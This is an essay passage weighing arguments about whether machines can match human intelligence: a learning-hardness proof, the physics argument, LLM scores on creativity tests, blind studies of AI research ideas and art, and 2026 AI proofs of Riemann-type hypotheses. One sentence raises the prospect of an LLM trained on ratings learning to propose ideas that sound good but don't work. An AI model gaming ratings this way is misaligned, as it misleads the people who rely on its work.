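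Here, s is a situation, B is the set of possible behaviors, Bₛ is the set of behaviors suitable in s, n measures the size of the situation, and ε(n) is a small margin that must not shrink too quickly as n grows. If 10 of 1,000 possible replies are suitable, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and the program has to do only a little better. This requirement sounds easy for the engineer to meet, which makes the negative result seem more impressive.

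The proof connects her task to a problem that computer scientists already consider intractable. Given examples with yes-or-no answers, one must determine whether some short program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than chance, with a guarantee that one of the two is true. If the engineer had an efficient method of learning, she could run it on these examples and see whether it beat chance, which would solve the problem efficiently. So no such method exists if the problem is as hard as computer scientists believe.

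Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, points out a gap between the informal argument and the proof. D is the distribution of human behavior in the informal argument, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including ones that look nothing like human behavior. The theorem therefore shows that no method can efficiently learn *every* such distribution, which leaves open whether human behavior is one of those that can't be learned.

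The same reasoning would rule out things machines can already do. Applied to the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection, instead of human behavior, it would "prove" that no machine can learn to classify them, although machines have done so since 2012. It would even "prove" that no machine can learn to tell dark images from bright ones. Problems that are hard in general often have easy special cases. For example, working out whether a long list of logical conditions can all be true together is hard in general, but easy if each condition involves only two variables.

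Human behavior is highly structured. People mostly write grammatical sentences and make legal chess moves, and a learning system can have built-in tendencies that suit these patterns. Children learn to behave like people from limited experience, presumably because evolution gave them such tendencies.

To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behavior mathematically and show that learning it is hard. Special cases that no system could learn to predict, such as messages people encrypt with a secret random key, would not show that machines fall short of human intelligence, because other people can't predict those messages either. Guerzhoy adds that nobody has proved that learning from human behavior is tractable, either.

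LLMs already predict what people write next far better than chance. This suggests that human writing is not one of the cases that are too hard to learn, though it does not refute the theorem, which concerns how the difficulty grows with the size of the situation. And a model that developers reward for correct proofs does not have to learn how a human mathematician would have behaved.

### The argument from physics

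The main argument that machines *can* match people, which underlies Deutsch's case for AGI, is that the brain is a physical system and a universal computer can simulate any physical system. Landgrebe and Smith criticize the second premise, the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which Deutsch proposed in 1985. To reach a conclusion about intelligence, the argument also needs the premise that an accurate simulation of a brain, connected to suitable senses and limbs, would perform as well as the brain does.

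People who believe in an immaterial soul may deny that the brain alone produces human thought. Gödel called the brain "to all appearances" a finite machine, but thought the mind might not be reducible to it. Penrose accepts that thinking depends on physics but denies that a computer can simulate all of that physics. He suggests that the brain uses unknown quantum effects in microtubules, tiny structures inside cells. Critics reply that the brain is too warm for such effects to matter much to its neurons. Without Penrose's argument from Gödel, there is little reason to expect uncomputable physics in the brain, but the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle is still a conjecture.

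The added premise is less controversial if it concerns only performance. Chalmers distinguishes what it takes to simulate a person's physical actions from what it takes to produce awareness. Someone who accepts the Chinese room argument can agree that a simulated brain would give the same answers as a real one and still deny that it would understand them.

Landgrebe and Smith's best objection is that nobody will ever have the information to run such a simulation. In quantum mechanics, multiplying the initial state of an isolated system by e^(−iHt/ħ) gives its state after time t, where H represents the system's energy and interactions. Simulating a brain would require H and the initial state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, plus everything around the brain that affects it. Storing even one byte per particle would take 100 trillion terabytes. They add that the simulation would reproduce only one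 possible course of events.

This is a good reason not to expect anyone to copy a particular brain atom by atom. But a simulation could be intelligent without following the original exactly. A simulated mathematician whose thoughts diverged from the real one's after a second could still be a good mathematician, just as identical twins can both be clever while leading different lives. Intelligence also probably does not depend on every atom, since brains keep working while their molecules are constantly replaced. How much detail a simulation could leave out is an open question.

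A more modest version of the argument does not rely on the disputed principle. If human intelligence comes from ordinary matter arranged in a certain way, no known law of nature would prevent people from building another such arrangement. The result might not be a digital computer. Lucas also thought a very complex artificial system might begin to have "a mind of its own", but said it would then no longer be a machine in his sense. Someone who wants to know whether people could build an artificial equal has no reason to adopt that definition.

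Landgrebe and Smith hold that nobody can obtain the necessary models in practice, and they accept that this is compatible with simulation being possible in principle. Their "never" is therefore a prediction about what people will manage to build, and the argument from physics can't refute it. That argument doesn't show when, how or at what cost such a machine could be built, and it would still apply if building one took ten thousand years. Nor does it support the idea that larger LLMs will be enough. Predicting whether and when machines will match people requires looking at what existing machines can do and how quickly they are improving.

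## How do machines score on tests of creativity, and how do people judge their work?

On tests of creativity, LLMs score about as well as the average person and sometimes better, but their answers resemble one another far more than people's do. In one pair of experiments, experts preferred an LLM's research ideas to human ones when they had only read them, but the preference disappeared once researchers had tried the ideas out. People's opinions of poems and pictures also depend on whether they believe a machine made them.

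### Uses for a brick

One of the oldest tests is the alternative uses task, which asks for as many creative uses as possible for an everyday object. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a brick, where building a house is a typical answer and using it as a paperweight is a more creative one. Raters may score how many answers there are (fluency), how unusual they are (originality), how many different kinds there are (flexibility) and how detailed they are (elaboration).

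An LLM can list dozens of uses for an object in seconds, which makes it hard to compare fairly with a person. Suppose their ideas are equally good on average, but the person gives five and the LLM gives fifty. The LLM's best idea will probably be better, simply because it had more chances.

Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024), in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, gave this task and two others to GPT-4 and 151 people. They found GPT-4 more original even after adjusting for the number of answers. But Huang, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, point out that GPT-4 first listed everything it could, and the researchers then cut its list to the length of each person's. They also describe a study that limited the number of answers in advance, in which the AI's advantage was several times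 smaller. The two studies also differed in task and scoring, so the way they limited answers may not fully explain the difference in results.

### Ten unrelated words

The divergent association task takes a few minutes, and a computer can score it. Test-takers list ten single-word English nouns that are as different from each other as possible in all their meanings and uses. Names and technical terms don't count.

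The scoring program uses GloVe, which assigns each word a list of numbers based on which words appear near it in a huge collection of web text. Words that people use in similar contexts get similar lists. The program measures how similar each pair of words is (the cosine of the angle between their lists) and calculates:

score = 100 × (1 − average similarity of all pairs)

In Zhuo and colleagues' examples, pairing "shoes" with "soccer" lowers the score, while pairing "rosemary" with "prickle" raises it. Scorers usually take the first seven valid words, which make 21 pairs. If the average similarity across those pairs is 0.2, the score is 80.

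The test asks for only ten nouns, but psychologists use it because people who do well on it also tend to do well on longer creativity tests, including the alternative uses task.

### The average person and the best people

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared LLMs with 100,000 people from five English-speaking countries. Each LLM took the word test 500 times, each time in a new conversation. GPT-4 scored higher than the average person, and Google's GeminiPro scored about the same. Of a longer list of models released up to June 2025, several beat the average person, but none beat the average of the top half of people.

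Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues conclude that a gap persists between LLMs and the most creative people. But their comparison is lopsided because it compares the better half of the human lists with all of an LLM's lists. If 100,000 copies of GPT-4 took the test, the top half would also beat GPT-4's average. Some people probably made the top half only because they happened to think of a good list that day.

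*Human versus Machine Creativity* (Shen and Uzzi, 2026) makes a fairer comparison, using the whole range of scores from about 10,000 people and 200,000 LLM answers. HKU Bulletin's *Beating the Bot* (2026) reports that people and LLMs both averaged about 79, but people's scores ranged from around 35 to 95, while the LLMs' stayed between about 70 and 85. The LLMs gave twenty times as many answers, so they should have produced most of the very high scores if their scores varied as much as people's. This is much better evidence that the best lists come from people, who also produce the worst ones.

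LLMs scored lower when the researchers told them to answer as a genius such as Leonardo da Vinci or Marie Curie, according to *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity*, an earlier version of the study. But when Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues raised GPT-4's "temperature", which makes it choose less likely words more often, its average score rose to 85.6, higher than 72% of the human scores.

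The percentage of people an LLM outperforms depends heavily on who took the test. Chen and Ding (2023) reported in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* that GPT-4 outperformed 96% of people, even when set to always pick the most likely word. The average person scored about 75 in Wenger and Kenett's *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), about 79 in Shen and Uzzi's study, and about 81 in Zhuo and colleagues'. An LLM that scored 80 would therefore beat the average person in the first two studies but not the third, although small differences in how the studies scored the test may explain part of the variation. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' volunteers found the test through friends, social media or the news, so they may have been more interested in creativity than most people.

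### Do bigger models do better?

Zhuo and colleagues gave the word test to 35 LLMs, 700 times each. The models ranged from 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters and included ChatGPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are much newer than GPT-4 but no longer the best available. Larger models scored higher on average, but the gains shrank with size. For OpenAI's models, the fitted curve is

score = 66.8 + 11.37x − 2.87x²

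where x is the base-10 logarithm of the number of parameters, apparently in billions. The curve peaks at x = 11.37 / (2 × 2.87) ≈ 1.98, or just under 100 billion parameters, and then falls. So it actually predicts that the largest models will do worse than medium-sized ones.

That prediction is unreliable because a curve of this shape always has a peak, even if the real scores only level off, and because the sizes of the OpenAI and Anthropic models are estimates made by people outside those companies. Scores also depended heavily on who trained the model. At the same size, models from the French company Mistral scored about 12.5 points higher than Alibaba's Qwen models, nearly twice the standard deviation of the human scores.

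The results suggest that adding parameters alone will not raise scores much but, like the AAAI survey, they provide little evidence about other methods.

### What a human test measures in a machine

The word test may work for people because the ability to think of distant words usually accompanies other creative abilities. Researchers would have to show that the two also go together in machines. Similarly, vocabulary size is a fair guide to how much a person has read, but it can't be used that way for a dictionary, which contains more words than anyone knows.

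Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, object that the word test measures only novelty, when a creative idea must also be valuable or fitting. They compared LLMs with two programs that aren't creative, one that picks random words from a dictionary and another designed to score high. When they used a version of the test that also accounts for appropriateness, smaller models often scored as the most creative. More advanced models gave more fitting but less novel answers, perhaps because of how developers train them to behave.

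Another problem with the alternative uses task is that it is older than any LLM, so the training data may contain the questions, good answers and even the scoring rules. Huang and colleagues recommend treating LLMs' scores on such tests as upper limits until researchers repeat the experiments with new questions.

Perhaps because of such differences in method, reviews of the research disagree about who does better. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants and found almost no average difference between people and AI, with AI scoring 0.05 standard deviations lower (g = −0.05). Huang and colleagues list four comparisons in which LLMs outscored the average person by 0.52 to 2.61 standard deviations. The Holzner review includes more studies but mostly older models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

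LLMs do less well at longer writing. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues measured how much the meanings of words varied within a text, and found more variety in human haiku and movie synopses than in GPT-4's. The human haiku also strayed further from nature, the traditional subject, so writers may score higher on this measure by ignoring the rules. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also cite research in which LLM stories passed tests of creative writing three to ten times less often than stories by professional writers.

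These results matter mainly for what Legg calls minimal AGI, which requires only the abilities most people have. They give little support to the claim that LLMs lack the ordinary person's ability to think of unusual ideas. But being able to name ten unrelated nouns doesn't make someone a great novelist, so the tests can't show whether a machine could write a great novel.

### Research ideas on paper

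In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) tested a task closer to real creative work. They paid 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language, to write one research idea each. They matched each idea with one on the same topic from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The system searched for relevant papers, generated 4,000 candidate ideas for each topic, removed near-duplicates, and ranked the rest by repeatedly comparing pairs. An LLM rewrote the human and machine ideas in the same style so that reviewers could not recognize the source from the wording.

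Seventy-nine experts reviewed the ideas without knowing whether a researcher or an LLM had written them. They rated the LLM's ideas as significantly more novel than the researchers' ideas, though perhaps slightly less feasible. The researchers had only ten days to write theirs, and some may have saved their best ideas for their own papers.

### Research ideas after the experiments

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had 43 researchers carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the LLM's. Each researcher received a random idea from a topic they had chosen, spent about 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the main method. A new group of 58 experts reviewed the results, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives average scores out of 10.

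| | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | LLM ideas, on paper | LLM ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the LLM's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The LLM's ideas ended up lower on each, but the differences were not statistically significant when Si and colleagues counted each project once. When they counted all 181 reviews separately, the human ideas scored significantly higher on several measures, but reviews of the same project are not independent. The LLM's early lead therefore disappeared, but it remains uncertain whether the human ideas were better.

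It also casts doubt on how well the experts judged the ideas on paper. Their scores usually correlated only weakly with the scores the same ideas received later, and the LLM ideas that had seemed most exciting tended to turn out less exciting than the others. An LLM trained on people's ratings of ideas could therefore learn to propose ideas that sound good but don't work.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and later models have not clearly closed the gap. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six newer LLMs write over 90,000 research proposals using only papers published through 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers in the same four areas of computer science published in 2026. By the study's score, the proposals' ideas matched those in the human papers only 18% as well as the human papers' ideas matched each other. The proposals often took up the same problems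 as the human papers but seldom the same concrete approaches.

A brilliant proposal might match no human paper, and a transformational one probably wouldn't match any. So Zhong and colleagues also asked experts to review proposals and human papers without telling them the source of each. The experts rated the proposals lower than the papers, especially on their chances of success, and gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper.

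This comparison favors people, because many human ideas fail before publication, while the LLMs' proposals were not filtered this way. The six LLMs also included Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which are smaller or cheaper than their makers' best models. Still, the result agrees with *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026), which found that AI-generated ideas contained 28.5% of the following year's new research keywords, while human papers that built on the same earlier work contained 36.5%.

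### Why so many answers are the same

Si and colleagues' system generated 4,000 ideas for each topic, but only about 5% remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates. Models also repeated themselves on the word test. In Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' study, "microscope" appeared in 70% of GPT-4's lists, and "ocean" appeared in more than 90% of lists from GPT-4-turbo, a later version. The most common word in people's lists, "car", appeared in 1.4% of them.

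These figures exaggerate the difference, because they compare one LLM with 100,000 people. The LLM also has no memory of its earlier conversations. A person who took the test 500 times, with their memory of it erased after each attempt, might often say "microscope" too.

Wenger and Kenett avoided this problem by comparing different LLMs with one another. They tested seven, each from a different company, and 102 people. On the alternative uses task, the LLMs were about as original as people on average, but their answers were more alike. The average distance in meaning between two LLMs' answers was 0.46, compared with 0.74 between two people's, on a scale where 0 means identical. The LLMs were also more alike on the word test and on a third test, which involves starting from a word such as "candle" and repeatedly writing down the next word that comes to mind.

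The difference remained when Wenger and Kenett compared only one-word answers, so phrasing alone didn't explain it. They also told the LLMs to be as novel, original and bold as possible, and promised them $200 for the highest score. This raised the distance to 0.58, still well below the human figure.

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) describes a larger study by Jiang and colleagues that found the same pattern, which they called an "Artificial Hivemind". It suggests that LLMs resemble one another because developers train them on much of the same web text and with similar methods. If so, users cannot get greater variety just by switching between companies, and developers may have to change how they train LLMs to provide it.

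LLMs can also make people's work more alike. In a 2024 experiment, Doshi and Hauser had 293 people write stories, some of them with help from GPT-4. Wenger and Kenett report that the stories written with GPT-4 were more creative but also more similar to one another. Across studies, Holzner and colleagues found that people working with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on creativity than people working alone, but their ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse.

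*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) also found that ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 were less varied than human ideas in all five of its datasets. In most of this research, every LLM gets the same short prompt. In ordinary use, people ask different questions and supply their own material, which should make the answers more varied. But the experiments with human writers suggest that this does not remove the problem.

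Similarity between answers does not prove that an LLM copied them. Two mathematicians who independently find the same proof have both been creative in Boden's psychological sense. But if a thousand novelists ask an LLM for an original plot and receive nearly the same one, at most one of them can publish something new. An LLM can still get a high average score on a creativity test when its answers are nearly the same, because the test scores each answer separately.

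### When people do not know who made it

Moruzzi's *Artificial Creativity and General Intelligence* (2020) reports a 2019 survey in which 203 people, many of them academics or students, judged two paintings and two pieces of music. An AI system had made one of each, but the participants did not know this. Of the participants, 41% called the human painting creative or very creative, compared with 29% for the AI painting. For the music, the figures were 35% for the human piece and 20% for the AI piece.

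There was only one work of each kind, so the people who chose the works could easily have picked a good human painting and a poor AI one. Both AI works also came from systems much weaker than today's. Yet when participants had to choose between buying a painting by a person and one by an AI, 90% chose the person's. That question was about AI paintings in general, with none shown. Just over half of the same people thought AI could be creative.

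Brian Porter and Edouard Machery ran a much larger blind test with poems in 2024. Each of their 1,634 participants read five poems by a famous poet, such as Shakespeare or Emily Dickinson, and five that ChatGPT had written in that poet's style. Participants identified the source correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and they judged the AI poems to be human-written more often than the real ones.

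People who guess at random are right about half the time. People who do reliably worse must be noticing a real difference between the poems and misinterpreting it. Porter and Machery suggest that ChatGPT's poems were simpler, and that readers with little experience of poetry thought the human poems were hard to understand because a machine had written them. In a second experiment, participants also rated the AI poems higher on qualities such as rhythm and beauty.

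The poems did well with ordinary readers, but that does not make ChatGPT the equal of Shakespeare. Many people find a pop song easier to enjoy than a late Beethoven quartet, and poetry experts might have judged the poems differently. ChatGPT was also imitating styles that people had invented, which is exploratory creativity at most.

### When a label changes the rating

A test can measure prejudice against AI work only if people believe they know who or what made it. So in 2023 Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues showed people paintings that were all made by AI, but randomly labelled each one as the work of a person or an AI. People liked the paintings with the human label more, and rated them as more beautiful, more profound and worth more. In Porter and Machery's second experiment, readers who believed an AI had written the poems also rated them lower.

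The lower ratings for beauty are hard to defend. The painting looks the same whatever the label says, so the label must have influenced how people see it or how they report what they see. Huang and colleagues also describe people as systematically biased against AI creativity.

Ratings of profundity and worth are different, because people may reasonably care how a work was made. A soldier's letter from the front can move a reader partly because the soldier risked their life while writing it. If the reader learns that the letter is fiction, the same words are no longer evidence of what a real person went through. Someone who accepts Kelly's view that creative achievement depends on a human community has a similar reason to rate the AI painting lower.

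Blind and labelled ratings therefore bear on different claims. If people cannot tell human and machine work apart, and rate them equally when they don't know the source, a lower rating for work labelled as AI-made is not evidence that the machine performs worse. It may reflect a belief that the machine lacks experience or intention, which is a claim about its inner life.

### Bias, or a better test?

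People may also change their minds about which abilities matter. In experiments published in 2023, Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin found that people who had read about advances in AI rated distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human than other participants did. They called this the "AI effect".

One explanation is that people are protecting their sense of being special. Reading that machines have become better at one thing is no evidence that other things matter more, and an ability that was essential to being human should still be essential after a machine acquires it. Someone who always replaces an ability they considered essential with another as soon as a machine has it can never discover that machines have matched people.

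But the question "What is essential to being human?" may invite a comparison. Asked what makes a bat special compared with other mammals, most people would say that it flies. Compared with birds, they would mention its fur or its milk. Neither answer is biased. Similarly, a person who has just read about machines that reason may compare people with machines instead of animals, and their answer might change even if their beliefs about people don't. Even a real change of belief would be about what it means to be human, not about what intelligence requires.

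People can also have good reasons for giving up a test. Psychologists asked people to list unrelated words because scores on the task correlated with other creative abilities in people. If an LLM can name ten unrelated nouns but can't come up with research ideas that work, it makes sense to conclude that the task is a poor measure of creativity in machines. The research-idea experiments led to a similar correction by showing that experts' first impressions of an idea were a poor guide to its value.

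The difference is whether the reason for rejecting the test would also apply to people. A critic who says that the word test ignores usefulness can apply that standard to everyone and say in advance what a machine would have to do to meet it. But a critic who thinks the test was good enough for people, and objects only when machines pass, needs some evidence that the machines' success does not carry over to other creative work. Such evidence exists for the word test and for research ideas on paper. It would be much harder to find for a proof of a famous conjecture, because the proof is the creative work that the tests are supposed to predict.

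## Have machines made original discoveries?

Machines have made original discoveries in mathematics. In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that nobody had proved before, including the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in the field. This refutes the popular form of the origination version, which holds that a machine can only do what people know how to order it to do. It is also evidence against the recombination version, though mathematicians are still working out how new the ideas are. It has little bearing on the inner-life version, because people can check a proof without knowing whether the machine understood or felt anything.

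### Move 37

Before 2026, the usual example of machine originality came from the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo played a five-game match against Lee Sedol in Seoul. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where strong players rarely play so early. Some commentators suspected a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game and later the match.

AlphaGo had first learned to predict the moves of human experts, and it estimated the chance of a person playing move 37 at about one in ten thousand. It chose the move anyway because it had also learned from games against itself and could search ahead for winning positions. A system trained on human examples can therefore depart from them. But the rules of Go are fixed, so move 37 is exploratory creativity at most.

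*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) suggests that AI has now made a discovery in mathematics comparable to AlphaGo's move 37. Mathematics is a harder test than Go because mathematicians often have to invent new concepts before they can solve a problem.

### What the Riemann hypothesis says

Prime numbers, which only 1 and themselves divide, become rarer as numbers get larger. A standard formula estimates that there are 78,627 primes below one million. The true number is 78,498, so the estimate is off by 129. In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann connected the size of such errors to the zeta function:

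ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Here s is a complex number, which has a real and an imaginary part. The sum only works when the real part is greater than 1, but mathematicians can extend the function to other values. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. If he was right, the error in the estimate of the number of primes up to x is never much larger than √x, which is 1,000 when x is one million.

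The weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis says that the real parts of the zeros are all below some fixed number less than 1. If that number were 0.9, the error for x = 10¹⁰⁰ could be around 10⁹⁰, compared with 10⁵⁰ under the full hypothesis. Until 2026, mathematicians could only exclude zeros from a region that narrowed as the imaginary part grew. On October 6, OpenAI released a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis by one of its models. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich, quoted in thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), wrote that a person who had done this would instantly have won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics.

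### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in a four-page note that he had proved the full Riemann hypothesis with Claude, the company's AI model. The announced proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a wider family of functions.

Zvi Mowshowitz quotes much of the note in his newsletter, thezvi. Alpöge wrote that he had chosen the approach of combining two very different ideas that already worked together in a "toy" version of the problem. He then guided Claude to a setting where the same combination might work for the real one. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me".

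The proof descends from an argument by Sergei Stepanov about a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method limits how many solutions an equation can have. It requires a polynomial that is zero at every solution, with each zero repeated many times, as (x − 3)² repeats the zero at 3. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repetitions. If there are N solutions and each zero repeats at least m times, then:

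N × m ≤ d, so N ≤ d/m

For example, if a polynomial has degree 1,000 and every zero repeats 50 times, it has at most 20 distinct zeros. Mathematicians find repeated zeros by differentiating the polynomial, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a derivative.

Alpöge and Claude therefore needed a substitute for repetition. They used theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries, and chained them together so that each lift imitated a repetition. The proof applies this method to a sum over the primes and their powers up to some number X. Claude suggested using √X lifts, so the chain has a thousand lifts when X is one million, and it grows without limit as X does. Alpöge wrote that Claude had amazed him like this tens of times, and he picked this suggestion as the one most likely to astonish other mathematicians.

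He also admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) also reports that he acknowledged having only a limited grasp of some of the mathematics.

This admission is a serious problem for the origination version. Lovelace assumed that a person had to supply the method. Alpöge supplied the general direction, but he can't have supplied the details of a method he did not fully understand even after Claude produced it.

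Most of what people know about who did what comes from Alpöge, and he works for the company that sells Claude. On the other hand, by praising Claude he gave away much of the credit for the most famous proof of the century. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought Alpöge had clearly played a central role in telling Claude which ideas to explore. He compared the pair to a skillful jockey on a very fast horse, in a news report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

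Even the direction of the work may have come partly from a machine. The timeline in Alpöge's note begins with a result about determinants, related to Stepanov's method, that OpenAI had announced on October 6.

### How people checked 17 million lines

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean instead of an ordinary paper. In Lean, a small program called the kernel tests every step against basic axioms of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that an AI model's output depends on statistics and may be wrong, whereas the kernel applies exact rules and rejects any invalid step.

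Lean can only confirm that the code proves the statement it contains. If that statement defined the zeta function wrongly, the code might be a perfect proof of something else. Volunteers who work on Lean and on Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, spent a day checking for this and other problems. They describe what they found in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

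- Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

The proof was also much longer than necessary. On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published a version with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and a more readable one with about 300,000 lines. Both prove the same results and have passed independent checks, according to the Techno-Science article *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The article adds that many journalists repeated Alpöge's statement that Claude's explanation in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000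 pages, which he later said was a joke.

### Did the proof need new mathematics?

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, stated a standard for such a proof eight months before it existed. In a March 2026 interview quoted in Understanding AI, he said that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are "pretty sure" that a solution requires creating a new type of mathematics or discovering a new connection between two previously unrelated areas.

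If Tao was right, the proof contains at least one of these. But mathematicians could have been wrong about what the problem required, and the existing tools may have been enough. We can only find out by reading the proof.

Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at the University of Oxford, contrasted Alpöge and Claude's proof with OpenAI's earlier proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. He said OpenAI's proof used many things that people had "toyed with" but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. At first glance, he thought Alpöge and Claude's proof used "completely different ingredients", according to Hindustan Times. James Maynard, a Fields medallist also at Oxford, said it was too early to tell how much of the proof was a deep conceptual breakthrough and how much relied on existing techniques.

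Mathematicians had more time to study the quasi-Riemann proof. Less than two weeks after the proof was released, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had worked through it, and one mathematician called the implications "staggering".

If Keating is right about the quasi-Riemann proof, a critic could call it a recombination of human ideas. The critic would then have to claim that combining known ideas is not creative, even when the best specialists in the world had tried some of those ideas and failed to combine them. Few people would say that about a human mathematician. The proof is therefore a better argument against the second premise of the creativity objection, about what creativity requires, than against the third, that machines can't have it.

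Since Keating and Maynard commented on the full Riemann proof, Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has explained its basic argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, he found that the distribution of primes is surprisingly connected to elliptic curves, complex multiplication and theta functions. A central idea is to construct objects that must be highly divisible but can't be very large. A simple case shows why this is useful. A whole number that is divisible by one billion and lies strictly between minus one billion and one billion can only be zero.

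This looks more like Tao's new connection than his new type of mathematics. It may not quite meet his standard, though, because these subjects were already known to be related. Riemann used a theta function in his 1859 paper, and number theorists have long used the conflict between divisibility and size to prove other theorems. The way the proof uses them together to control the zeros seems to be new. Rubinstein's longer, 265-page account is still incomplete, so experts may yet find a new theory in the proof or a simpler explanation of why it works.

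The proof is at least not a copy of someone else's. Nobody had published a proof before, and the only known rival is an unfinished manuscript by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome. Masullo worked without AI, partly because he didn't trust it with his ideas. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad of Stanford University, said the manuscript takes a completely different approach. Claude may still have learned many of the proof's parts from its training data, as human mathematicians learn from books.

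### Hundreds of problems, mostly from one prompt

The quasi-Riemann proof was one of 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on October 6, covering 372 problems from all over mathematics. OpenAI had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, and the model succeeded on roughly 9% of them. In most cases OpenAI used a single prompt, asking the model for a full solution even if the problem was open. The average solution took about as much computing as three hours of reasoning with the company's public models.

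Nobody chose an approach for most of the October problems, so a critic who credits Alpöge with the Riemann proof because he chose the approach can't use that argument for most of these results. The quasi-Riemann proof was one of the few that didn't use the single prompt.

OpenAI has not said which problems the model failed to solve, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). It published Lean code for only 127 of the solved problems and the model's reasoning for ten. It also withdrew three of the manuscripts that had no Lean proof. A list of failures would be a good test of the recombination version. If the model solved problems that needed only known techniques but failed at those that needed a new theory, that would suggest a real limit, at least for this model.

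Another suspicion is that AI does well mainly by finding counterexamples. To disprove a conjecture, one exception is enough, and a computer can sometimes find it without any new idea. In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler conjectured that no four positive fifth powers add up to another fifth power. In 1966 a computer search found that they can:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

The two Riemann results can't be explained this way, because both are claims about infinitely many zeros, and no single example could prove either claim.

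Finding some counterexamples also takes new ideas. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how often the same distance can occur among n points in a plane, and for decades mathematicians thought that cleverly arranged grids were close to the best possible. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found an infinite family of arrangements that do much better. Searching individual cases could not have established this, because the improvement has to hold for ever larger numbers of points. One mathematician, quoted in Alberto's *The Month AI Conquered Math* (2026), took the result as proof that AI can have "original ingenious" ideas.

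A week later, human researchers adapted the main technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. This reuse is better evidence of originality than praise, because the technique was new enough that specialists had not already used it on the second problem, and general enough to work there.

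### People asked the questions

Riemann, not Claude, decided that the zeros of the zeta function were worth studying, and generations of mathematicians agreed with him. Likewise, OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems for its model. One could therefore defend a narrower form of the origination version, on which machines can find answers but can't originate the questions.

By that standard, many people's best work would not count either. The Fields medallists mention in their declaration that they often suggest problems to their students. A student who solves one still gets credit for the solution, and nobody says that Andrew Wiles lacked creativity because Pierre de Fermat had stated the theorem that Wiles proved.

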